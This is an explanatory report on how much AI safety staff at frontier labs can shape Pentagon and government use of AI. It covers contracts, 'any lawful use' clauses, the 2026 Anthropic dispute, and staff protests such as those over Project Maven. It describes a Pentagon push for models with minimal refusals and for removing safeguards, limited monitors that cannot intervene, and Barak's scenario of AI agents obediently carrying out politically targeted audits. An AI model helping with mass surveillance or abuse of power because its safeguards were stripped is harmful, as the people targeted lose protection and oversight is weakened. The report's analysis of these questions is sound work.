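# Whether AI safety researchers in frontier labs can shape government and military use of AI

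## How military AI contracts are made and who takes part

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They supply armed forces and security agencies as well as businesses and the public. Their best-documented military customer is the US defence department, the Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Its staff use the models for office work, intelligence analysis, cyber operations and combat planning.

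Some lab employees object to parts of this trade or want conditions on it. They include safety researchers, who work on making models behave as intended and preventing serious harm from them, and policy staff, who write usage rules and deal with governments. Their influence depends first on whether they can persuade their leadership (the chief executive, other top executives and the board). It also depends on whether they can detect misuse after a contract is signed and get the contract ended, and on whether a company's refusal changes what the government does. Their influence varies from one stage of a contract to the next because different people control each stage.

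### From first talks to daily use

Talks normally begin with a company's sales staff. Google's 2025 Pentagon award went to its government sales arm, Google Public Sector, and a vice president there announced it (Kelly, 2025). OpenAI has a similar arm and a head of national security partnerships. The buyer that year was the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which in July 2025 announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (CDAO, 2025). The government can spend far less than that maximum.

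Lawyers settle the contract's legal form. DefenseScoop reported that OpenAI's award was a prototype "other transaction" agreement. Agreements of this type fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for US government purchases, which supplies standard clauses and a default framework for disputes. Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that limits on use, termination rights and remedies therefore exist only as far as the two sides write them into the agreement.

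The government gets expert advice as well as software. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of paperwork on the four 2025 deals, which reporters obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", to brief officials on where AI is heading, and to send engineers and policy experts to "tabletop exercises", which are simulations of real-world scenarios. They also agreed to provide "risk forecasting", or predictions of the dangers that future models might pose. Safety researchers are the obvious people to do that work, but it makes them advisers to the Pentagon with no vote on what it does. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict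 of interest when they report on the risks of their own products.

Policy staff and lawyers negotiate the terms of use, and the chief executive takes over when the stakes rise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft clauses by email with a Pentagon under secretary from December 2025 to March 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. Only company leaders can sign or refuse a contract, but its terms can change after signing. The Pentagon and OpenAI amended their 2025 agreement more than once by the end of February 2026, so staff who missed the first round of negotiations had, in principle, another chance to influence the terms.

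Many models reach military users through a firm other than the lab that built them. The Pentagon got Claude, Anthropic's model, largely through Palantir, a data analytics company approved for classified work. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) treats that route as separate from the $200 million pilot. Amazon's cloud business also hosts Claude for classified customers. Smaller firms such as Ask Sage run platforms that let military teams use several companies' models on sensitive data. In Fortune (2026), Ask Sage's founder estimated the market for such services at about $2 billion. When a lab sells through a reseller such as Palantir, the lab has one agreement with the reseller, and the reseller has another with the government. The lab's restrictions bind military users only if both agreements include them.

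Safety researchers do most of their work before a model is delivered. They train it to refuse some requests, test how it fails, and build the filters around it. They can also supply the company's arguments in contract negotiations, because they know things about the model's behavior that a sales team doesn't. When Amodei explained Anthropic's proposed limits to the Pentagon in January 2026, he based them on the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and said he did not want to second-guess military expertise.

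Safety researchers normally have no part in choosing the customer, setting the price or signing. They also don't control the government's acceptance tests. The court found that cloud providers and the Pentagon ran their own security tests and evaluations before each new Claude model went into operational use, and that Anthropic neither performed nor supervised them. Anthropic did answer questions and requests. The lab is even less involved in daily use. Tillipman quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling his staff in March 2026, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

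### Who led the talks in 2026

Emil Michael, under secretary for research and engineering, was the Pentagon's main negotiator and answered to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Hegseth met Amodei in person on 24 February. Michael, deputy secretary Steve Feinberg, acquisition chief Michael Duffy, spokesman Sean Parnell and general counsel Earl Matthews also attended, according to *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down*. Amodei brought Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck.

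Altman spoke for OpenAI. The Information reported that Katrina Mulligan, the head of national security partnerships, and Boaz Barak, a member of the technical staff who has focused on safety, helped him explain the signed deal to worried employees. Barak's reported role came after the signing, so it is unclear whether he had any say before it.

### Usage policies, "any lawful use" and the safety stack

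A usage policy lists what customers agree not to do with a model. Policy staff write it, and they can loosen it for particular buyers. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes contractual exceptions for selected agencies. By January 2026 the company's terms for Pentagon work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They still barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Companies call such bans red lines. The second covers fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack.

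The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the policy for Pentagon work was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly see how the military used the model.

An "any lawful use" clause, also worded "all lawful purposes", removes the list and lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows. Hegseth made it the Pentagon's standard in a memo of 9 January 2026, which the Department of War (2026) issued as its AI strategy. He told the under secretary for acquisition to put the clause into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and he wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also wanted the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to adapt and test a military version. His stated reason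 was that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the work of making a model do what people intend.

The word "lawful" sets a limit, but the government is usually the first to interpret it and often the only one to do so during an operation. Anthropic's narrower complaint about surveillance was that legislators wrote the existing law before AI could assemble scattered data about millions of people, so a use can be lawful simply because nobody foresaw it.

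The safety stack consists of the refusals that researchers train into a model and the filters and monitors that the company runs around it. Unlike the policy and the clause, these technical safeguards can stop a request when someone makes it, whereas a contract gives grounds for complaint afterwards. Safeguards can also block legitimate work, which gives any military buyer an argument against them. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners had to adjust the arrangement so that the agency could do its job.

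Companies and the government therefore bargain over refusals. One contract document that the Pentagon released called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. OpenAI told reporters for The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that the document was a draft and that it had rejected the phrase. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version but later withdrew the confirmation, and the Pentagon then said that no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. On either account, the Pentagon asked for fewer refusals. If OpenAI's account is correct, someone on its staff had a chance to object to the phrase and did so.

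Tillipman asks which prevails if a filter blocks a request that an "any lawful use" clause permits. She reads Hegseth's memo as favouring the clause, since he told his department not to buy the sort of model that declines a lawful order.

### Cloud, classified network or device

What a lab can see of its model's use depends on where the model runs. In an ordinary cloud deployment, the model runs in a data centre and users send it requests over a network. The lab can keep its filters switched on, update them, and look for patterns of misuse. In an "edge" deployment, a copy of the model runs on hardware in the field, such as a drone or a vehicle, and the lab may have no further contact with that copy.

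A classified network is a government computer network for secret material, usually with no connection to the company's own systems. It can also be a cloud, so a lab's "cloud-only" promise rules out running its model on drones but does not mean the lab can monitor how the model is used. The Pentagon grades its systems by Impact Level. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled but unclassified information, and level 6 covers information classified up to "secret". Google offers an air-gapped appliance, which runs its cloud software on hardware with no outside connection. The appliance was authorised for level 6 work in May 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

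A lab may have little control over the government version of its model. In Claude's case, a monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but the monitor could not intervene and Anthropic could not read the scores. Anthropic also could not see prompts, change the model or shut it down. To alter anything, it had to train a replacement and offer that for testing.

OpenAI claimed a stronger position for its 2026 deal. *Our agreement with the Department of War* promises cloud-only deployment, a safety stack that OpenAI controls, and employees "in the loop" who have government security clearance and may see some classified work. An amendment of 27 February lets OpenAI engineers work inside military commands. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, so outsiders cannot tell what these employees may inspect or whom they may tell.

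### Timeline

- 14 July 2025: the Pentagon announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- 9 January 2026: Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" clause into all AI contracts within 180 days, that is, by 8 July.
- 24 February 2026: Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.
- 26 February 2026: Amodei refused in public.
- 27 February 2026: President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced a supply-chain risk designation, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which shuts it out of some or all defence work.
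- 27 February 2026: OpenAI signed a deal for classified networks.
- 2 March 2026: OpenAI announced changes to the deal's wording after a backlash.
- 26 March 2026: a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, sided with Anthropic in a first ruling, which Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* contrasts with the next one.
- 8 April 2026: the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the designation before it.
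- Late April 2026: news of Google's classified deal broke, days before Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026).
- 1 May 2026: the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, the list in Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*.
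- 27 August 2026: Lin's court struck down a designation that Hegseth had made under one procurement statute.
- 25 September 2026: the D.C. Circuit upheld, by two votes to one, a designation under a different statute.
- 13 October 2026: Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

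### Five levels of influence

"Influence" can mean anything from being heard politely to changing how a country fights, so it helps to separate it into levels. The examples below are all invented and involve a lab selling a defence ministry a model to sort drone footage.

1. Consulted: leadership asks staff for their view. The sales chief requests a note on how often the model mistakes farm tools for rifles, reads it, and sends the contract off unchanged.
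2. Changed the wording: staff get a term added, removed or tightened. The lawyers insert a sentence that forbids the ministry to strike anything on the model's word alone.
3. Gained a check on use: someone outside the chain of command can see what happens and act on it. Two cleared researchers read a weekly sample of the ministry's requests and can suspend an account.
4. Stopped or ended a contract: the company declines to sign, or withdraws. The researchers find footage of a street protest at home, take it to the chief executive, and she terminates the deal.
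5. Changed what the government does: the ministry stops analysing protest footage, with this lab's model or with anyone else's.

The levels run roughly from weak to strong, but staff need not reach them in order. A well-timed briefing, at level 1, might persuade the ministry to drop the protest footage, at level 5, before anyone drafts a clause. More often, staff achieve level 4 without level 5. The lab walks out and its staff celebrate, but the ministry has a new supplier by the end of the month.

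### What would have happened anyway

Researchers' influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without their effort. Suppose they ask for a ban on some use of AI and the ban appears in the contract. They changed nothing if the chief executive had already decided to insist on it, or if it repeats a law that binds the government anyway.

In military contracting, the government's main alternative to one AI lab is another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic at the February meeting that he had "many other vendors to choose from". Michael had reached a framework with OpenAI before Anthropic's deadline ran out, according to an account in The San Juan Daily Star. Altman expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

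Replacing one lab's model with another's is rarely instant, though. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reports that a senior official conceded Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rivals lagged in specialised government work, and Trump's order allowed six months for the phase-out. As a hypothetical example, if a rival would take over a contested use nine times in ten after a six-month gap, a refusal would prevent the use one time in ten and delay it the other nine. If the first lab could have run a monitor and the rival runs none, refusing may lead to a worse outcome than signing.

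Staff can also have influence that leaves no public record. An executive who expects a revolt may never propose a contract, so there is no open letter or resignation to count. Nobody can observe what would have happened without staff pressure, so the evidence has to be indirect: whether leaders had taken a position before employees spoke up, whether a competitor had already agreed to the same terms, and whether the government continued the disputed use with a different supplier.

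## Four views on how much influence safety staff have

Researchers, executives and outside critics disagree about which of these levels staff can reach. Some safety researchers think they gain influence by taking part in military work. Writers who look at the labs as workplaces have more confidence in the threat to stop working. Several people who objected to Google's Pentagon contract have concluded that executives make the decisions and that staff have little influence once a government applies pressure. Others think that neither employees nor companies should set the limits. Some people hold parts of two of these views.

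### Influence comes from taking part

Boaz Barak, the OpenAI researcher who helped explain the company's Pentagon deal to colleagues, wrote a personal essay after the signing in which he argued, without enthusiasm, for taking part. He would rather AI companies worked on science, healthcare and education before weapons or spying, and if someone has to do weapons or spying work, he would prefer it to be another company. But he assumes that someone will supply the military, and he asks what a safety researcher can usefully do about it.

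Barak's main fear is a government that uses AI to keep itself in power. Authoritarian states have needed large, obedient bureaucracies. In East Germany, one per cent of the population served as informants, on top of the full-time secret police. Human officials can refuse an order or leak information, whereas AI agents might obey whoever controls their training or instructions. Barak imagines the US Internal Revenue Service replacing its workforce with AI agents and its leaders ordering tax audits of their political enemies. Each agent might be well aligned and still comply, because it would see only one taxpayer's file and could not know why its superiors had picked that person. A human auditor could work out the reason from the news.

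Barak wants labs to handle this danger as they handle biological and cyber risks. Labs already test how far a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, and they build safeguards to match. He proposes the same routine for mass domestic surveillance and for high-stakes automated decisions such as selective prosecution. Researchers would build evaluations of the risk, track the results, and publish at least the process when the details are secret. Safety researchers are good at measuring things and improving the numbers, so this plan gives them a central role.

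He also thinks that critics of the OpenAI deal spent too long on the "legalese". He sees the contract mainly as a shared understanding between the company and the Pentagon about what the models will and won't do. The safety stack and OpenAI's own on-site engineers back it up. He argues that the filters don't need to be perfect, because mass surveillance takes a very large number of requests and anyone attempting it would have to get round the filters repeatedly without being caught.

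The argument needs at least four things to be true:

1. If one lab declines, another will supply a comparable model, so that staying out prevents little.
2. The lab keeps enough control of its safety stack to use it inside classified networks.
3. Large-scale abuse looks different enough from ordinary work for a monitor to pick it out.
4. The government mostly acts in good faith, or at least doesn't set out to defeat the safeguards.

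Barak acknowledges some weak points. Secrecy makes abuse harder to find, and he wrote that it was too soon to know whether the contract's protections would be enough. He wanted OpenAI to start with the least risky uses, and he was glad that the deal left out intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA). He was confident that researchers could learn to measure these risks with enough time, but he was less sure they would get that time.

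Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher known for his work on reasoning models, trusts institutions less but reaches a similar practical conclusion. According to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*, he publicly backed the revised wording and said that people's safety should not depend on trusting either the labs or the spy agencies. He wants democratic processes to close the remaining gaps before intelligence agencies get access, and he worries that people will slowly get used to skipping that step. He also said he would become more involved in policy at OpenAI because research is moving so fast that researchers need a voice in policy decisions.

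Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, came to make the same argument from the top of a company. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders obtained a promise that its technology would stay out of military hands, along with an independent ethics board. The board met once, in 2015. Lovely recounts in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that two years later the founders tried to break away from Google, which raised their pay, and they stayed. Hassabis later told his biographer that he had at first wanted to make safety "trustless", or independent of anyone's goodwill, but then decided to build "trust that was actually useful" and have a seat at the table so he could help decide safety issues as they came up. Alex Turner quotes and disputes these remarks in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

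Hassabis also gives a geopolitical reason. Asked in 2025 why Google had dropped its ban on harmful applications of AI, he said that nobody could assume democratic values would win, and that "we need to work with governments". He stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 but kept a senior role, becoming Google DeepMind's chairman and its parent company's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

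The best reply to Barak concerns the fourth premise. One of his critics argued that a tenant and a landlord may both understand that the landlord fixes the dishwasher, but the lease matters when he doesn't. The critic asked why anyone should expect good faith from a department that had just tried to punish Anthropic for holding to its terms. The second premise also looks doubtful, at least at Google. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, interprets Google's 2026 contract as requiring the company to remove any technical safeguard that blocks a lawful government use. On the third premise, Barak and his critics disagree over how far surveillance would stand out from ordinary data analysis.

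Another problem with the argument for a seat at the table is that it is hard to disprove. If a contract turns out badly, the person at the table can always say that it would otherwise have been worse. Turner grants that this may be true of Hassabis. Testing the claim requires deciding beforehand what a seat should produce. On the scale of influence used here, Barak's argument implies that staff will reach at least level 2, a change in the wording, and it depends on their reaching level 3, a working check on use. If staff take part for years and are only ever consulted, the argument has failed by that standard.

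### Influence comes from scarce labour

This argument uses terms from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who dislike what their organisation is doing can leave (exit) or try to change it from inside (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that keeps them from leaving at the first disappointment. In a frontier lab, exit and voice depend on each other. An employee gets a more careful hearing if rivals would readily hire her, but once she leaves, she can speak only from outside.

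In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield used Hirschman's idea of voice to explain why AI researchers had been winning arguments with their employers. He distinguished two sources of their influence, their authority as experts and their bargaining power.

Authority comes from belonging to what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their field works and want the same policy. Nuclear weapons scientists and strategists formed one before the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. The research Belfield draws on suggests that such groups persuade best under five conditions:

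- the issue is new, uncertain and prominent;
- the experts can reach the people who decide, and understand them;
- the subject is technical, has respected data, and fits the norms of existing institutions;
- the decision is still at an early or technical stage;
- the experts are more credible and more united than their opponents.

Bargaining power is the ability to make the other side worse off if it refuses to agree, while withstanding the consequences oneself. It can work without persuading anyone. A chief executive may think his researchers are quite wrong about surveillance and still give way because he can't train the next model without them.

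Barak and Brown rely mostly on expertise, and Belfield's conditions suggest that this was easier when he wrote than it is now. He warned that the terms of debate would harden and that the subject might become entangled with wider politics. The debate is now past its technical phase. By early 2026 President Trump was calling Anthropic a "radical left, woke" company, according to Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026).

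The labour argument is stronger in this respect because it works even on executives who have stopped listening. Its best-known statement comes from a 2019 interview with Hassabis, which Belfield quotes at the start of his paper. Hassabis advised researchers to "vote with their feet" and said there weren't enough of them to go around, so each had a lot of power. Figures from the time supported him. Specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and one estimate put the worldwide supply of talent as low as 22,400 people, though another put it at 300,000. In a small British survey, 16 per cent of people working in AI said they had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers.

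Belfield took five conditions for bargaining power from labour economics and judged that four favoured AI researchers in 2020. Their companies sold to the public and had to keep services running, so a dispute would hurt the companies quickly. Production depended on skilled people who were hard to replace. Demand for those people exceeded supply. Many of them were willing to act together or to leave. The fifth condition, the structure of bargaining, favoured employers, because few technology workers belonged to unions and non-disclosure agreements kept people quiet even after they left.

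These conditions have since changed in different ways. Customers can still punish a company. Some ChatGPT users cancelled their accounts over OpenAI's Pentagon deal and switched to Claude, which rose to the top of Apple's app chart, The Decoder reported. The billion-dollar pay packages that Lovely mentions suggest that the most sought-after researchers are scarcer than ever. The bargaining structure, the weak point in 2020, may be improving. According to *‘Nice face of the devil’* (Breese, 2026), an interview with the former DeepMind research engineer Sofia Liguori, one resignation led Google to reverse course on silencing former staff. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that staff at DeepMind's London office will soon vote on a union that would negotiate for 1,200 people.

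Most of the evidence on the other side also comes from Google. Current and former employees told Nolan that their leverage had shrunk since 2018, when protests helped end the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon scheme for analysing drone footage. Layoffs across the industry have made people more cautious. A former employee who resigned over Maven said that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which makes organising harder. In 2024 the company fired 50 employees who protested against a contract with Israel. Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the 2026 Pentagon deal when news of it leaked, but Google went ahead with the deal. One researcher said that the number of signatures later reached about a thousand and that some colleagues didn't know the letter existed.

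In an appendix, Belfield describes employees as possible "veto players", people whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. He thought that in 2018 management and the government had believed they were the only two players, and were unprepared for employees to be a third. In 2026 Google's management changed the status quo without the employees' agreement. This may be partly because the product was different. A company that builds a special system for drone footage needs engineers to work on it, and they can decline. But a general-purpose model already exists when the Pentagon asks for it, so the employees who object have already done most of the work, without intending it for the Pentagon.

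The most serious objection to the labour argument follows from Belfield's own definition. Bargaining power is relative, and the government can harm a company too. Google's leaders had just watched Anthropic receive a supply-chain risk designation for refusing the government's terms. They could also tell staff that nearly every competitor had accepted similar terms. If an executive expects to lose more by offending the Pentagon than by losing fifty researchers, the researchers may fail to change the decision even if they have considerable bargaining power.

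Lovely answers part of this. Asked whether rivals would simply take over a contract that Google dropped, he replies that rivals have employees too and that refusals set precedents. Early in 2026, nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 at OpenAI signed a joint letter opposing the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. He says the aim is to make capitulating more damaging than resisting. He also thinks time is short, because the labs are trying to build systems that automate AI research. If they succeed, they can replace their most expensive workers with computer chips. Researchers would then lose their power, so he urges them to use it before that happens.

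An individual's influence also depends on timing. Turner thought that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, could have stopped the company's deal on his own by threatening to resign. Dean left in August 2026 to start a firm in which Google will invest. Google had signed the deal in April, so his departure came too late to use as a threat in those negotiations.

### Leadership decides, and staff influence fails under pressure

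Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent months trying to stop that deal and resigned after it went through. He concludes that "society cannot rely on ethics-motivated people standing firm". He accepts that some people do stand firm, but argues that they don't do so reliably enough for anyone to plan around.

He supports this with the history of DeepMind's commitments. The sale to Google in 2014 came with the promise about military and intelligence use. In 2018 DeepMind and several of its leaders pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that breaks international norms. In February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the announcement of new principles without those bans, and he later said in an interview that nothing about the principles had changed. The classified deal that followed states that Google's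 technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon.

Turner argues, roughly, that a promise is easy to make but may be very hard to keep once a government objects to it. By then the person who made it has shares in the company, friends among the staff and a sincere belief that he does more good inside than outside. In Turner's view, only conscience holds that person to the promise, because the company can rewrite its principles, let a board lapse or leave an employee's proposal unanswered. Executives therefore sign, and employees learn about it afterwards, as Turner did through a messaging group at a quarter to midnight.

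The damage can also build up over time. Turner argues that when people who signed a pledge stay on after the company appears to have broken it, everyone who negotiates with them learns that safety staff won't act even at their own clearest red line. That makes their next commitment or warning less credible. Turner directly disagrees with Hassabis, who thinks staying gives a person influence.

Andreas Kirsch, another Google DeepMind research scientist, independently reached the same verdict on Hassabis's approach in an essay called *Trust is not Governance*. This group objects that trust in a leader, however well placed, gives nobody else the means to check or overrule him. Kirsch said publicly that he was "ashamed" of the Pentagon deal. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has 'Lost Its Moral Compass'* reports his criticism alongside that of René Mayrhofer, the security leader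 who resigned. Mayrhofer complained that staff neither debated nor even heard about such choices: "It is just decided by top-level management." Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) notes that several others have publicly tied their resignations to the contract. They include Liguori, who told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she left over present military contracts and not over speculative fears of an AI apocalypse.

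Neither Turner nor Kirsch argues for giving up. Turner wants arrangements that still work when the people inside them lose their nerve, such as binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that a company can't quietly dissolve. Ultimately, he wants legislation. By this argument, staff should spend less effort winning over a sympathetic executive and more on obtaining rules that would bind that executive's successor.

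Anthropic is the obvious counterexample, because its leaders refused the Pentagon's terms and suffered for it. Their refusal fits the claim that leadership decides, but not the claim that commitments give way under pressure, unless Anthropic is unusual. A reader commenting on a longer version of Turner's story, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, suggested that it is, because it has a legal mission besides profit and a small group of independent trustees has the final say. If that explains the refusal, it supports Turner's preference for structures over character. But Amodei may equally have held the view himself, in which case the refusal depended on who runs the company.

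Turner's inference from the Google contract also has a gap. He reasons that if senior people had used their influence, the text would contain at least one binding limit. That would follow if Google's staff had had a fair chance to press for one, but many of them didn't know about the negotiation, according to the account given to Nolan. OpenAI's deal caused a public row within days, and the company changed some of the deal's wording. The difference between the two companies might be due to secrecy and timing, which staff can do something about.

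### Neither staff nor companies should decide

The arguments so far concern whether safety staff can shape government and military use of AI. Two groups with very different aims object that staff have no right to do so.

The Pentagon's leadership holds that voters elect a government, the government commands the armed forces, and the law limits both. In its view, a company that adds its own limits is using its private opinion to interfere with lawful orders. Hegseth built this principle into his instruction on "any lawful use", and he called Anthropic's refusal "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". The argument has force even without his tone, because knowing how a model fails gives safety researchers no special standing to decide when a country should use force, and voters can't remove them. Sam Altman accepted much of this on OpenAI's behalf when he told his staff that operational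 decisions were not theirs to make. According to The Decoder, he also said that the company would work through democratic processes and would refuse unconstitutional orders.

For this to protect the public, the law has to cover the dangerous uses, the executive has to obey it, and courts or legislators have to be able to find out when the executive disobeys. The first condition already looks doubtful, as Anthropic's complaint about surveillance law suggested. Legal experts told Nolan that agencies may buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyze it with AI, which can amount to mass surveillance. The other two conditions are hard to check in classified work, where officials interpret "lawful" out of public view.

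Barak's essay may contain the best answer to the Pentagon's version. He can accept an elected government doing things he disagrees with, including going to war, but not using his system to undermine the democratic process and stay in power. A government that did this would be destroying the source of its own authority, so an appeal to elections can't justify helping it.

The other group wants legislators to set the limits, and so distrusts company red lines. David Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, agrees with Anthropic about surveillance and autonomous weapons and calls the supply-chain designation "a brazen abuse of power", but he thinks it was not Anthropic's place to set the limits. He calls what the company did "reverse regulation", in which a private firm sets rules for how public institutions may use a technology. He argues that when Anthropic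 writes such terms into a defence contract, it makes public policy for almost 350 million Americans who never chose its leaders and can't remove them.

He isn't reassured by the company's good intentions. He thinks a company that claims to act for everyone, and at its own expense, comes closer to taking Congress's place than an oil company that lobbies for its own profits, because the oil company still leaves the decision with Congress.

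Gantt also doubts that red lines last. Seven AI companies made voluntary safety pledges at the White House in 2023, and by 2025 most had quietly retreated from them. Anthropic has loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to deploy. A new chief executive or board could quietly revise the Pentagon terms too, and Gantt adds that shareholders might prefer that. Anthropic filed to sell its shares to the public in June 2026. Gantt also expects little from enforcement, because the company almost certainly can't monitor some classified uses and judges would be very reluctant to interrupt a military operation.

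His most original point is that if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, the people most likely to demand a law would have had less reason to do so. The terms would have taken effect with no hearing, protest or vote, and voters would have learned nothing about how the administration meant to use AI. He answers the usual objection, that Congress is too dysfunctional to wait for, by arguing that "the illusion of protection is more dangerous than its visible absence". His precedent is the Church Committee, the Senate inquiry that exposed domestic spying by the CIA and the FBI in the 1970s. Public anger followed, and in 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

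The precedent is less comforting than Gantt suggests. People could get angry about the spying only after it came to light, and classified AI work may leave fewer people in a position to expose it. The law didn't settle the matter either, since Gantt notes that Congress amended it in 2008 after further domestic surveillance by the NSA was discovered. His point about attention is also hard to square with the events of 2026. He says a quiet agreement would have prevented the spectacle that Anthropic's red lines caused, but Congress would then have had less to notice. Chatham House takes the dispute as a sign of gridlock in AI governance, which leaves open what should govern these contracts until there is a statute.

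Several of Gantt's apparent opponents agree with him that the rules should ultimately come from law. Brown wants democratic processes to settle the matter, Turner ends by asking for legislation, and Barak hopes that the labs' best practices will become law. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* describes Hassabis's similar call for a Frontier AI Standards Body within the US government, modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. That body would govern the companies, though, so limiting what agencies do with the models would require something else. The main disagreement is over what to do before such a law exists. Barak would build safeguards from inside, Lovely would have researchers use their bargaining power, and Gantt would rather the public see plainly how little protects it.

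### Three questions on which the views part

Much of what these views claim can be checked against what companies and governments have done, starting with whether executives yield to staff. Barak and Brown expect executives to listen to people who understand the models. Belfield's account of bargaining and Lovely's argument imply that executives yield when departures would cost the company more than the contract is worth. Turner and Kirsch doubt that executives yield at all once the government pushes the other way.

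The views also differ over whether anyone can see misuse and act on it. Barak's position depends on this the most, since he accepts a permissive contract in exchange for safeguards and people on site. The labour argument also depends on it, because employees can't strike over a use they never hear about. Gantt expects a company to be unable to see misuse in at least some classified settings. The Pentagon's position leaves oversight to the government's own lawyers, Congress and the courts.

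Finally, they disagree about whether a refusal changes what the government does. Barak assumes another supplier will step in. Lovely thinks a refusal can spread if employees at the other labs join it. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and gone elsewhere, but believes a second large company's refusal might have made the rest of the industry bolder. The Pentagon's leaders think a company's refusal should change nothing, and Gantt would object to a refusal that succeeded quietly.

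## Contracts that companies dropped after staff protested

People who think employees can end military work usually cite Google's Project Maven contract with the Pentagon. Thousands of Google staff objected to it in 2018, and about three months after they learned of it, the company said it would let the contract lapse. Google and Microsoft have since given up other military work in seemingly similar circumstances, although staff may have had less influence on those decisions.

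### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. It wanted software that would pick out vehicles and other objects in the footage and sort them into up to 38 categories. Conger and Cameron report in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* that the system could also track individuals as they came and went from different places. By that December, the military was reportedly using it against the Islamic State.

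Google joined in September 2017 as a subcontractor through ECS Federal, after a five-month competition in which Amazon also took part. The contract barred press releases unless both sides agreed to them. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes messages in which Google's defence sales team put the company's share at $15 million over 18 months and expected the programme to grow to $250 million a year. The Pentagon was also speeding up the security certification of Google's cloud, which one saleswoman, Aileen Black, called "priceless". Black warned her colleagues that the news would get out eventually and suggested releasing it on Google's own terms. Fei-Fei Li, then the head scientist at Google Cloud, feared it would be "red meat to the media", and Google made no announcement.

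Many employees learned of the project in late February 2018, when information about it appeared on an internal mailing list. The press reported it within days. Google replied that it was only supplying open-source software for use on unclassified data, that the software flagged images for a human to review, and that the uses were "non-offensive". Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million.

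These answers did not satisfy the objectors. Some thought that people, not algorithms, should do work that might lead to killing, and others wanted Google out of military work altogether. Gizmodo (2018) pointed out that if the software really was open source, as Google said in its defence, the Pentagon could go on using it without the company. Employees also complained that managers had promised an ethics policy within weeks and hadn't produced one.

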